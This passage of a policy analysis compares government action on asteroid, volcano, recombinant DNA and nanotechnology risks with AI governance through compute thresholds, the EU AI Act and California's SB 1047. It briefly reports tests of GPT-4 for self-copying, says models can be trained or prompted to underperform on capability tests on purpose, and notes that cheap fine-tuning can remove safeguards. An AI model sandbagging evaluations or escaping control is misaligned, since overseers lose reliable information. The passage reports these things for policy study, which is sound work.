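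NASA opened a planetary defence office in 2016. In 2022, in the first test of asteroid deflection, it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos and changed the asteroid's orbit. It is also building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that should launch by June 2028 and reach the 90% goal within 12 years. Funding remains uneven. SpaceNews reports that in June 2022 NASA took back $33 million of the $143 million Congress had appropriated for the telescope. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that funding constraints had delayed the launch by two years and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The programme that searches for asteroids from the ground had $41 million for 2025, and one full-time civil servant was in charge of the whole office.

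NASA also has an explicit evidence threshold. If an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, NASA must tell the White House, Congress and other agencies. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, and by the end of February new observations had cut the chance to almost nothing. A 1% rule works for asteroids because astronomers can check an orbit within weeks. The median AI expert's estimate of a 3% chance of extinction is also above 1%, but no comparable observation can confirm or dismiss it.

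Party politics explains little of this. Congress set its goals under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, the budget rose under Barack Obama, and NASA hit Dimorphos under Joe Biden. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science programmes by 47%, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*, but that proposal covered all of NASA's science, not just asteroid work. A political commitment to sending astronauts to an asteroid did help fund the search for asteroids. Asteroid monitoring is also popular with the public, and the inspector general cites a poll in which six in ten Americans called it a top priority for NASA.

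### Recombinant DNA: rules without a single case of harm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the product might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg postponed the work because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe.

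Two years later, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that a newly isolated enzyme could be used to splice DNA from almost any source. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes what followed. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of medical research, during most of the dispute.) In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues published four recommendations:

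1. Scientists everywhere should hold off on two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.
2. They should think carefully before joining other animal DNA to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.
3. The NIH should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

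Some researchers protested, but everyone observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end it. On the third evening, lawyers told them about legal liability and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might write their rules, which made them more determined to agree on rules themselves. The next morning they voted to resume work under safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to call for the pause. The new NIH committee met straight afterwards, 19 months after the biologists' first letter, and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

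The full guidelines of July 1976 assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on leaving, and a level of biological containment. The middle biological level required a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

This approach got around the missing probability. The risk from an experiment is roughly

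risk = e × h

where e is the chance that an organism escapes and survives, and h is the chance that it then does serious harm. Nobody knew h. But researchers could measure how well a weakened strain survived, so they could reduce e by a known factor whatever h turned out to be. Officials who worried about AI in 2018 had no safeguard whose effect they could measure in this way.

#### How the NIH enforced and relaxed the rules

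Members of Congress proposed several laws on recombinant DNA, but none passed. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill to create a regulatory commission died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The NIH could act without a law because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. The NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

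By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut infection. The NIH did not substantially change its rules until the end of 1978, then relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, blames part of the delay on guidelines that allowed for revision but set out no clear process for it. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. Restricting the experiments also made it harder to find out how dangerous they were. None of the feared hazards had appeared when Fredrickson wrote in 1991.

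The biologists had some evidence of danger, since SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and microbes had killed laboratory workers before. But scientists had already checked the most worrying comparison and found it reassuring. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. Walters writes that knowledge at the time gave "no firm basis for estimating the harms". The NIH nonetheless put binding conditions in place within days of the scientists' vote.

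The decisions in this case did not follow party lines. Republican presidents were in office when the scientists paused and when the NIH issued its guidelines, while Democrats controlled Congress, where the bills failed. The NIH began to relax the rules under Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, and went further under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. Other industrialised countries relaxed theirs at about the same time. Scientists' faith in their own autonomy explains more than party does. Fredrickson sees it as the central theme of the dispute, and it helps to explain why they preferred rules from the NIH, their main funder, to rules from Congress.

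### Volcanoes: a known frequency and few remedies

The last magnitude 7 eruption, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people nearby. It also cooled the world by about one degree, and the crop failures that followed led to famine. Ice cores suggest that eruptions of this size happen about once every 625 years, so the chance of another in the next century is about one in six. These figures come from two volcano researchers, Lara Mani and Mike Cassidy, in a 2022 statement from the University of Cambridge. They consider such a disaster hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid or comet impact with similar effects on the climate.

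Mani and Cassidy expect such an eruption to cost several trillion dollars. A loss of $2 trillion every 625 years averages $3.2 billion a year. Spending on volcanoes is worth only the share of that loss it prevents.

The United States spends about 1% of that sum on its national Volcano Hazards Program, which received $37.5 million in both 2025 and 2026 (Department of the Interior, 2026). The program monitors about 170 potentially active volcanoes in the country and its territories, mostly to warn people about ordinary eruptions. In 2019 Congress passed a law to create a national early warning system and authorised $55 million for its first five years, but never appropriated the full amount. As a result, up to 34 of the most threatening volcanoes may remain poorly monitored, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025).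 After a 2018 eruption in Hawaii damaged an observatory, Congress provided $73.4 million for repairs and new buildings there, more than it had authorised for the whole warning system. Healy and Malhotra found the same preference for paying after a disaster.

In *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes* (Gammon, 2022), Cassidy complained that volcanoes get "next to nothing". This is an exaggeration for routine monitoring in the United States, where the volcano programme's budget is close to the $41 million NASA has for finding and studying asteroids. The difference is in large projects. Asteroid researchers have a $1.6 billion space telescope and a deflection mission, while volcanologists have been asking for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than 20 years. The gaps are much larger outside rich countries. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and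 researchers don't know where most of the 97 large eruptions of the past 60,000 years took place.

#### What researchers want to try

Engineers have sometimes made a particular volcano less dangerous. *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* (Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani, 2023) describes an eruption through a crater lake in Indonesia that killed more than 5,000 people in 1919. Workers then dug tunnels that drained most of the lake, and the next eruption caused much smaller mudflows. But that eruption blocked the tunnels, the lake refilled, and mudflows killed about 300 people in 1966. In Cameroon, carbon dioxide from the volcanic Lake Nyos suffocated 1,700 people in 1986. A year later scientists proposed drawing off the gas through pipes, and by 2018 engineers had made the lake safe.

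Proposals for the largest volcanoes are much more speculative. Denkenberger and Blair's *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* (2018) found that researchers had suggested only five remedies in several decades. It raised the total to 64, including piling soil on a volcano to delay its eruption, but left their cost-effectiveness for later work. Another proposal, from within NASA, was to cool the magma under Yellowstone at an estimated cost of $3.46 billion. The World Economic Forum's *NASA has a plan to prevent the Yellowstone Supervolcano erupting* (2017) acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work. The US Geological Survey, which runs the volcano programme, says publicly that drilling at Yellowstone would probably achieve little and could be devastating if there were magma ready to erupt.

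Cassidy and colleagues accept that such projects are too risky to attempt soon, but they want governments to fund research into whether any could be safe. Muehlhauser found the same problem in AI policy, where it was unclear whether an intervention would help or do harm, and he proposed a similar response.

Neglect of volcanoes has continued through several changes of government. The Geological Survey reported in 2005, under George W. Bush, that many dangerous volcanoes lacked adequate monitoring. Congress passed its law 14 years later, under Donald Trump, and funding fell short under both Trump and Biden. Politics is more visible in the 2027 budget request, in which the second Trump administration proposed cutting the volcano programme by 21% while giving priority to its work on geothermal energy and critical minerals. Villafranca (2026) reports in *FY2027 Appropriations Update* that the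 House Appropriations Committee resisted the cuts to the Geological Survey in June 2026.

### Nanotechnology: a nearby problem took its place

Some people feared that self-replicating machines would escape and consume everything around them as raw material. Nobody had built such a machine or knew how to build one. In 2003 Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology.

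The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) set self-replicating machines aside and turned to nanoparticles, extremely small particles that industry was already making. It called for immediate research into their effects on health and the environment, and for regulation to control people's exposure to them. This focus is understandable, because laboratories can test whether a particle is toxic and regulators already knew how to limit exposure to harmful substances. Nobody was making self-replicating machines, so regulators would have had none to test and no manufacturers to inspect.

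The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) offered an ideological explanation, claiming that Sainsbury had already decided that nanotechnology raised no problems for society and wanted eminent scientists to declare it safe to end the controversy. By its account, the plan backfired because the report supported many of the critics. Even if this is true of Sainsbury, it does not explain why the two academies ignored the machines, since they were willing to recommend regulation that he had not wanted. Ministers' preferences may have mattered more afterwards. In a 2006 follow-up, the Royal Society praised the government for commissioning the study but urged it to involve independent scientists much more in acting on it.

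Official AI reports similarly shifted their attention from superintelligence to bias, privacy and accountability. Those problems were real, as the problems with nanoparticles were, and officials had some idea how to deal with them. The comparison fails on what researchers were trying to build, because industry had no programme to make self-replicating machines in 2004, while several well-funded companies were openly working towards general AI by 2018.

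### The four risks compared

| | An instrument was available | Few or no instruments were available |
|---|---|---|
| **Past cases gave a measurable frequency** | Asteroid impact: Congress set survey goals, underfunded them for years and later paid for a telescope and a deflection test | Large volcanic eruptions: governments monitor some volcanoes but have no means of preventing the largest eruptions |
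| **Nobody had observed any harm** | Recombinant DNA: scientists paused, and the NIH then attached safety conditions to its grants | Self-replicating nanotechnology: official advisers set the danger aside and turned to nanoparticles |

Governments did more about the two risks for which they had a policy instrument, and they acted fastest on recombinant DNA, where the evidence was thin. The US government restricted that research without proof of harm. This rules out the strongest version of the view that weak evidence explains inaction, which is that officials cannot act until somebody has been hurt. It leaves open a weaker version, that a government may demand strong evidence on a particular subject, as the British government did for AI in 2023.

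AI policy lacked more than an instrument. The biologists had asked for the rules themselves. They were the leading experts, they would bear most of the inconvenience, and their own staff were the people most at risk, so officials had little reason to suspect them of exaggerating. AI researchers had made no joint request of this kind before 2023, and the White House had heard in 2016 that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence.

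Few companies stood to lose money from the 1976 rules, because the biotechnology industry barely existed. Large industries that did stand to lose, such as tobacco and fossil fuels, delayed regulation for decades despite far stronger evidence of harm. Even in biology, some researchers moved abroad because they worried about inconsistent rules. Before 2023, wealthy companies were already developing AI and governments saw it as a source of growth, which may have contributed more to government inaction than any shortage of policy instruments.

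The table's columns also depend on government action more than they appear to. NASA had no tested way to deflect an asteroid in 2005 and has one now because it paid for the test. Engineers worked out how to make Lake Nyos safe after it had killed people. In both cases concern came before the instrument, so the lack of an instrument may be a result of neglect rather than its cause. The labels are also debatable. Monitoring is an instrument against volcanoes if the aim is to evacuate people, but it can't prevent crop failures on the other side of the world.

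Four cases chosen with hindsight would prove little even if the labels were perfect. Governments acted on two of the four risks, and with six possible pairs, there is a one in six chance that the pair would match the column of available instruments by luck. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because anyone choosing these cases already knows how they turned out. Three of the cases are also mainly American, and the other is British.

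The recombinant DNA case suggests a specific step governments could have taken on AI. The US government was already funding AI research and could have attached safety conditions to its grants without a new law. These conditions would not have applied to private companies, which later trained most of the largest models. Grant conditions were also becoming less effective in biology as industry's share of funding grew. American industry spent slightly less than the federal government on health research in 1986, but nearly 40% more by 1995. Grant conditions, used for recombinant DNA in 1976, were nevertheless still available for publicly funded AI research, and no group of leading AI researchers had asked the government to use them.

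## Whether instruments or concern came first in 2022 and 2023

Grant conditions would not have reached the private companies that trained the largest AI models, but all of those companies needed chips. Hwang suggested in 2018 that governments could steer AI through chips. In 2023, the United States and the European Union each agreed on rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If the lack of such an instrument had been holding governments back, the instrument should have appeared before official interest in catastrophe, but most of the dates show the interest coming first.

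### What made computing power easy to regulate

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate compute (chips and the calculations they perform) more easily than the other things AI developers need: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies supply it.

Large training runs are hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business had announced an AI supercomputer with 20,000 specialised chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts. The data centres for such machines can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. However, satellite images can't show what the computers inside a building are doing, and most large data centres also run ordinary software.

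The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. But anyone can copy an algorithm once a researcher has published it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government failed to restrict access to an encryption method called RSA.

Officials can also count chips and look up how fast each one is, but they have no good measure of a company's talent. The chip supply chain is extremely concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics chips used in data centres.

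Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and don't rate data, algorithms or talent high on any of them. Researchers had also found that general performance improved predictably as training compute grew, and the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years. A government that watched the largest training runs would therefore have anticipated most of the strongest general-purpose models, but it could have missed small specialised systems, some of which are also dangerous.

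### How to estimate training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

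A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The result is 63% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 6% of the 10^26 threshold in the American executive order of 2023. A model trained on the same amount of text would reach the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion.

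An official can check the answer by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached and the length of the training run. If a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that, it would train the model in the example in about nine days. It would pass 10^25 operations in about two weeks and 10^26 in just under five months.

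In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that companies report both estimates. The two can differ by a factor of two in an honest report, but a gap of more than ten times would suggest a false one. They also warn that no standard method covers every kind of model.

The main advantage of this measure is that it is available before training, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A developer has to plan the chips, the model and the data beforehand, and Erben and colleagues think it would usually know one to three weeks before the main training run that the model will cross a threshold.

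### Models that officials could name and test

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also gave governments something to inspect. In 2018 an official who worried about general AI had no product to examine and no clear list of companies to contact. By early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, only tens of organisations were developing frontier AI, and far fewer were well known to the public.

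People could also test these models for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. The group found that the model could not do this effectively. The result was modest, but the test gave people a way to try to investigate a vague fear about machines escaping control.

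Tests for dangerous abilities are better at showing that a model has one than at showing that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose.

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act regulated particular uses of AI. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough for the most severe risks. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it on fairly little hardware, so officials would struggle to find everywhere it is used. And a single user could cause widespread harm, for example by getting a model to design a dangerous virus. A model could also cause harm inside the company that built it, before anyone else has access. On this argument, governments have to regulate how companies develop models as well as how customers use them.

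### What the 2023 proposals asked for

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, was the main proposal for regulating frontier AI developers. It called for an official process to set safety standards, requirements for companies to register and report their work, and some means for regulators to enforce the standards, possibly including licences.

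They also suggested that the standards require developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it, let outsiders examine its behaviour, base the release decision on the results, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. A year later, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to write such regulation, listed similar requirements: risk assessments, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety and security measures.

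Some industry leaders also asked for licensing. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licences. Sastry and colleagues report that critics replied that licences would protect large companies from competitors and might let them capture the regulator.

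The critics had reason to be suspicious, since contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But officials now had less reason to dismiss the danger as something outsiders had imagined. AI experts had made a request somewhat like the one that helped bring in the rules on recombinant DNA.

None of the main ideas was new, and several had appeared among the 12 policies that Muehlhauser listed in April 2023. The later proposals still left important details open, such as where to set the threshold and how to test for some of the dangers.

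### The order of events

| Date | Event | Main subject or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2018 | OpenAI publishes figures on the growth of training compute | Research on AI progress |
| 7 October 2022 | United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China | Rivalry and military strength |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A product for the public |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter asks AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments | Loss of control and other harms |
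| 24 April 2023 | UK announces a £100 million taskforce on foundation models | National capability and safe AI |
| 30 May 2023 | AI researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction | Catastrophic AI risk |
| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations | Safety and national security |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Systemic risk from general-purpose models |

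The figures from 2018 showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Later data gave a slower pace, but both sets of data showed that a few companies were spending rapidly growing sums on a resource that officials could measure. No government set a compute threshold in response.

The first major American rule on AI chips came four years later and had a different aim. According to Sastry and colleagues, countries imposed such controls to slow their rivals' technological progress, especially in military capabilities. The American rule stopped companies from selling China the chips most useful for AI, and restricted equipment and software that China could use to make its own. It did not cover consumer chips, such as those for gaming.

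This shows that before ChatGPT existed, the US government could already define a class of AI chips and restrict who bought them. Having this instrument did not immediately make officials interested in catastrophic AI risk, but less than eight weeks passed between the restrictions and ChatGPT's release, which is too short for a fair test.

ChatGPT and then GPT-4 brought general-purpose AI to public attention. The March letter called on laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. It also called for officials to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The statement of 30 May was a single sentence calling reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as two of the field's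 most prominent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Some official concern came before the statement. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The order of events therefore doesn't show that the statement caused ministers to care. More likely, the products, the public alarm and private conversations all had some effect.

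The UK taskforce is also hard to place in a simple sequence. Ministers announced it in April to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make AI safe. It later became the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated on assessing the risks of the most capable models. Like the American chip controls, it began with aims close to a government's usual economic or strategic ones, but Britain then turned it towards catastrophic risk.

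### Did a missing instrument hold governments back?

The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, defined partly by a speed of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach the general threshold in about 12 days.

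The administration imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Fischer and colleagues had struggled to connect with AI in 2021. Two years later, officials had found a reason and a way to apply it to AI without new authority from Congress.

This is strong evidence against the view that governments ignored the risk because they had no instrument. The legal power, the ability to count chips and the evidence that compute mattered all existed before the concern did. Officials combined them after people began to take the danger seriously. They might have done so earlier if a government had assigned someone to look.

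But earlier work on instruments probably affected how quickly they acted. The executive order came only five months after the extinction statement, which is fast for a rule with precise technical definitions. Part of the order's approach to AI safety came from a measure designed for rivalry with China. It required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained very large models. Researchers had already suggested a rule of this kind to close a possible loophole in the chip controls, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could still rent them.

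Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this well. Public attention made action possible, and people who already had proposals could use the opportunity. The shortage of worked-out policy instruments before 2023 may therefore explain why governments, once interested, responded slowly and chose reporting duties first. It explains much less well why they had shown so little interest before then.

Britain is a further complication. About two months before Sunak publicly discussed existential threats, the white paper described a reporting duty that ministers chose not to introduce.

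EU member states included general-purpose AI in the position on the AI Act that they adopted on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so they must have begun this work before it. Their main difficulty was dividing responsibility between the company that makes a general-purpose system and the company that puts it to a risky use. Concern about extinction doesn't explain why this work began, but the threshold for models with systemic risk came a year later, after the alarm of 2023.

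### What new evidence did officials have?

After the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, officials still had no past case of an AI catastrophe, and nobody had found a reliable way to calculate the probability of one. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could still make all their objections to the forecasts. A government that insisted on a past case or a reliable probability in 2018 should have still insisted on one in 2023.

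The new models did provide evidence about timing. Until 2021, the reason officials most often gave for setting the risk aside was that general AI was far off. A system that could write code, pass professional exams and discuss almost any subject made this harder to believe, even for officials who thought it fell well short of human intelligence. Obama had expected people to see general AI coming, and in 2023 many people thought they could see it coming.

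It had also become easier to tell what experts thought. The White House heard in 2016 that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. In 2023 some of the most respected people in the field publicly disagreed, and company leaders joined them. Signed statements can make it unreasonable for an official to dismiss a danger as science fiction, even though they can't establish how likely it is.

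The evidence explanation therefore holds in a weaker form. Officials seem to have needed visible progress in AI and warnings from people they trusted, but they didn't need a measured frequency of harm or a tested remedy, at least to impose a reporting duty.

The thresholds themselves had little evidence behind them, and nobody had shown that AI becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues think European legislators probably chose their figure to capture the most advanced models of the time. No publicly known general-purpose model had reached the higher American figure when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. Such thresholds are sensible ways to choose whom to monitor, but they fall far short of the proof of effectiveness that evidence-based policy usually requires.

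Governments' low evidence threshold for a reporting duty in late 2023 is nevertheless easy to defend, because such a duty supplies missing information. For the same reason, their earlier failure to introduce one is harder to excuse.

### The same governments changed course

The US and British governments both changed their approach to AI without a new party or leader. Joe Biden had been president for almost two years when ChatGPT came out and was still president when the US government issued the order. Sunak was prime minister both when the white paper called specific regulation of large language models premature and when the British government began to speak of existential threats.

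This counts against the claim that ideology alone had settled the matter, because new products and open letters should have made no difference if the commitment to growth and light regulation had been decisive. It does not show how much either government was willing to give up. The American threshold was above every known general-purpose model, so the order placed no immediate reporting duty on existing models, and even an administration that cared a great deal about innovation could easily accept it.

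No country met the most demanding request, the pause that the March letter called for. There were good reasons to reject it, including doubts about enforcement and about whether a short pause would reduce the risk at all. But the choice is also what one would expect from Campbell and Kay's work on solution aversion. Ministers became more willing to discuss the danger when they could respond with research, tests and reports.

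The chip controls support the ideological explanation better. Some critics feared that the policy would push China to build its own chip industry faster and leave the United States with less control in the long run. Others answered that China had been trying to build one for years. The US government went ahead even though nobody could be sure the policy would achieve its aim and chipmakers warned that they depended on trade with China.

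Muehlhauser had hesitated over measures against catastrophic AI risk because he was unsure whether they would help or harm. Officials acted despite the same uncertainty when the aim was to keep ahead of a rival. This difference is hard to explain without considering political priorities.

A partial defence is that export controls were an established power with experienced staff, and officials could see whether chip shipments fell. They had no equivalent measure of whether a safety rule had lowered the probability of a catastrophe. But fewer shipments would not show that the controls had achieved their aim of weakening China in the long run. Officials accepted a measurable intermediate result for export controls and could have done the same for safety rules, for example by counting how many large models outsiders had tested before release.

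All of this evidence comes from a single episode. In the six months after November 2022, officials saw more capable models, heard new warnings, read better-developed proposals and noticed that voters were interested, so the order of events cannot completely separate these influences. It shows most clearly what already existed before 2023, including the chips, the legal powers and the basic idea of monitoring compute.

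### Why compute thresholds have become less reliable

A fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more compute for training. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds equals about a year and a half of growth. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months.

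More efficient training lets developers achieve the same results with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026 and fall below the EU threshold by 2027. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these efficiency gains as the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation through compute. It adds that developers can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which may also keep the new model under the threshold.

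These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would spare officials from examining many ordinary models, but they would miss more of the efficient ones. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU figure to 10^26, so that officials can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. They accept that this would leave out some capable smaller models, because the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

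France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to argue that their model should not count. People can evidently want the same change for different reasons, so a vote to raise the threshold would be weak evidence of whether safety or industrial policy motivated it.

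#### Compute spent after training

Compute thresholds also assume that a model's abilities are largely fixed when training ends. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it reason at length before answering, or generate many answers from which the system picks the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that does much more work at run time. Ansari points out that the EU threshold, the American order and the UK's voluntary approach all ignore run-time compute.

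Erben and colleagues think a threshold for developers shouldn't include the compute used to run a finished model, since other companies and users decide how long to run it. They would count compute used to run a model during training, for instance to help it learn from its own attempts at a problem, which is becoming more common. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute budget on the later stages of training that improved the model's reasoning.

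*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute would put most of that compute to good use. Even so, it warns that improving models by running them longer could break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. One possible fix is to keep the 10^26 threshold for all models and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for those whose later training helps them benefit from longer running times.

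The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is below the EU's current threshold, but it would then count if it had received such training. However, if tens of models exceed 10^25, many more must exceed 10^24, and regulators would need another way to decide which deserved attention.

#### The rules in late 2026

The EU threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that a model above it poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

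According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems. They did not delay the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

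Companies that modify someone else's model usually avoid the duties of the original developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modification normally brings duties only if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For the model in the example, that threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with some extra training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so a company could remove a model's safeguards while staying far below the threshold.

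The American order is no longer in force, but compute remains part of some state laws. California's SB 53 counts the compute used to retrain a model toward the total, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, warns that training compute may quickly become a poor guide to risk. It was a better guide before 2023, when progress came more from larger training runs and less from running models for longer. A reporting duty introduced in 2020 would have covered the few companies then building the largest models and given officials several years of practice before training compute became a less reliable guide.

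## What governments did once they had instruments

Governments behaved differently even once they could all copy the same policy instruments, which suggests that a lack of instruments was not the whole reason for inaction on catastrophic AI risk. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked whether governments had adopted 15 measures that would help officials learn about AI risks, such as registers of models and reports of incidents. The European Union had fully adopted nine, and China and South Korea three each. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted one, a national institute for AI safety.

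The count exaggerates the gap a little, because most of the EU's nine measures come from a single law, the AI Act. Still, any of the other governments could have passed a similar law.

### California's bill of 2024

California provides an unusually clean test, because its legislature sent the governor a finished instrument. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety protocol that included tests for "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI doing something that would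 be a crime if a person did it, or other harms of similar severity.

The strictest provision would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations.

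In April 2023, Muehlhauser listed 12 ideas, including audits, incident reports, information security and a means of shutdown, and wrote that nobody had worked them out well enough for a government to adopt immediately. Sixteen months later, California's legislators had worked out those four well enough to adopt.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

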